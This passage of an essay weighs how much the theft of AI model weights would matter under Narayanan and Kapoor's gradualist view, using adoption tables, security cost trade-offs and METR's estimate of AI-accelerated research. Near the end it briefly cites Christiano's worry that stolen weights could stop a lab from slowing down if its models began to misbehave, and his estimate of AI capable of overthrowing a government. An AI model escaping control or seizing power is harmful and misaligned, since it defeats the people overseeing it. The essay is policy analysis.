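| 6 months | 83% | 69% | 97% |
| 1 year | 42% | 17% | 66% |
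| 3 years | 14% | 2% | 26% |
| 10 years | 4% | 0.2% | 8% |

For a theft, the last column is probably an upper limit, because it assumes that firms can't start preparing until they have the new model. If adoption is slow because firms have to digitise records and retrain staff, they can do much of that with the models they already have, so getting a better model five months early lets them finish less than five months sooner. The need for secrecy could also keep the model from most of the industry.

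Even a brief gain can be worth a lot of money. If the capability would eventually be worth $10 billion a year to the industry, five months of full use is worth about $4.2 billion, or about 420 times the cost of a $10 million spying operation. Gradualists can reasonably call such a gain limited because it wouldn't decide which country is more powerful, but it is large enough that companies should still guard against the theft.

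### From export controls to stolen weights

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument to America's export controls on AI chips. They say supporters admit the controls won't widen the gap with China by more than a few months, which would matter little "in a game of decades". They don't apply the argument to theft, but the same reasoning holds. A theft narrows the gap by about as many months as the controls are expected to add, so if those months matter little for export controls, they should matter little for theft.

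Their original essay mentions the theft of weights and a developer's publication of its own weights as two of several shocks that could suddenly spread a dangerous capability. They are concerned about misuse and want societies to be able to withstand such shocks. A gradualist can, without contradiction, worry about what criminals would do with a stolen model while caring much less that China had caught up.

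How much a theft matters depends on what counts as winning. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* If winning means building the most capable AI first, a theft shortly before that point could decide who wins. Narayanan and Kapoor think what matters is which country does more to spread AI through its economy. By that standard, a thief would still have to make better use of the model than its victim did to win.

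If winning means having the largest share of the world market, a stolen copy is even less useful, because the thief could hardly sell access to it. But the thief could use the copy to improve its own models, then sell them or give them away. American companies would then lose customers to those models, perhaps without ever learning of the theft.

### What security costs

If a theft takes only a few months off a company's lead, security measures can lose the company more time than they save. Suppose strict rules on who may see what slow its research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, but cut the yearly chance of a theft from 30% to 10%. If a theft would gain a rival five months, the rules prevent an average loss of one month a year, slightly less than the delay they cause. If the stolen model sped up the rival's research enough to gain it 9.8 months, as in the earlier example, the same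 rules would prevent an average loss of about two months a year and be worth having.

These numbers are invented and leave out misuse, but they illustrate how a gradualist might choose between security measures. Encrypting the weights and limiting who can copy them probably slow research very little, while keeping researchers in separate teams that can't discuss their work could slow it a lot, especially since companies learn so much from each other's staff.

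Loss of openness is a separate harm, and it comes mostly from government attempts to stop capabilities from spreading at all. Toner rejects such attempts, in response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by locking down weights, tracking chips and adding technical safeguards to models. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that real enforcement would require restrictions on open-weight models, on paid access to closed models and possibly on the movement of researchers between countries. Outside researchers would also find it harder to study the most capable models for safety problems.

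Gradualists compare controls on model weights with American attempts to control encryption software. The government restricted exports, proposed giving itself a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a good argument against bans on publishing weights, but a weak one against a company guarding its own weights, because doing so takes nothing away from anyone who already had access.

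Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks companies should give up much more. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that they should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a model during an intelligence explosion, and the company it stole from would no longer feel able to slow down if its own models began to misbehave. He thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that AI capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year. On that estimate, the five-month figure in the example is far too low.

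### Progress faster than expected

AI has improved faster than many gradualists expected. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a repeating loop. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling a conference of AI researchers to take it seriously, though without "losing sleep" over it (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, measured by the pace of earlier years. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

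Gradualists reply that their argument never depended on slow progress in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They also argue that benchmarks test what is easy to measure. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, without being able to do most of a lawyer's work.

This is a fair answer for the wider economy. Faster progress might even make a single stolen model less valuable there, because its replacement would arrive before most firms had finished adopting it. But the answer also means that no benchmark result can count against the gradualist view, so the evidence has to come from how quickly people put new models to use.

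### Adoption inside the laboratories

A more serious objection is that AI companies have adopted AI very quickly. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, even though coding assistants that can work largely by themselves are only a few years old. This matters because a thief that wants to speed up its AI research needs only its own laboratories to adopt the stolen model. If that takes six months instead of three years, the first five months bring 69% of the benefit in the table instead of 2%.

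In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. AI now writes nearly all the code for many software teams. These teams release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much better the software is for its users, and the teams still need engineers. Narayanan expects that in research, too, AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people do the vaguer work in between, and that work will limit the overall pace.

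Narayanan also warns that researchers can become individually more productive while their field slows down, which by most measures has been happening in science. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

METR's estimate is good evidence against the strong form of this reply, because it measures how much the models improved rather than how much code people wrote. On the same estimate, the effect still seems moderate. If Anthropic made two years of progress in one, and AI accounted for 0.8 of the extra year, the company would have made 1.2 years of progress without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large speedup for a company, but well below the multiplier of about 4 that a thief that has to catch up with its own models would need for its gain to grow within four months.

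### A thief that keeps coming back

The three-year example assumes a single theft, but a thief with ongoing access could keep its head start for years. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to economic growth, and the thief's whole economy starts using each new model five months early. Its output would be about 0.4% (5/12 of 1%) higher than without the thefts, or roughly $80 billion a year in a $20 trillion economy.

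Gradualists could reply that 0.4% doesn't change which country is stronger, and that the thief would still have to do all the slow work of adoption itself. They expect China to stay close to the United States through ordinary competition, so repeated theft would mostly produce the same outcome. The estimate also favors the thief because it ignores the need for secrecy.

The reply depends on growth staying fairly normal. If AI added ten percentage points to annual growth instead of one, the same five months would raise output by about 4%, and a country might well spend some of that extra output on its armed forces. The reply also doesn't address the leader's loss of time for safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about this than Christiano does because they think people can keep control of AI through ordinary oversight, without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

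### What would change a gradualist's mind

Recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to change Narayanan's and Kapoor's minds. Both acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, and Narayanan says their framework is correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. Automating more tasks wouldn't be enough, because Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck even if tasks are completely automated. Stronger evidence would be a company progressing several times faster after it removed people from the process of building its next model.

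If one company pulled ahead and its rivals fell further behind for a year or more, that would also be evidence against the gradualist view, because the forces that closed earlier gaps would no longer be working. Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed at which people adopt new uses of AI a key figure to watch. Rapid adoption in hospitals or other places where errors are dangerous would count heavily against their view, and so would a sharp and sustained rise in economic growth.

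Some of this evidence may come soon. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. If that happens and progress hardly speeds up, the gradualist view will have passed its hardest test. If progress speeds up dramatically, staff at the company that automated its research will know first, and anyone who waits for growth statistics before tightening security will probably be too late to protect the model whose theft would matter most.
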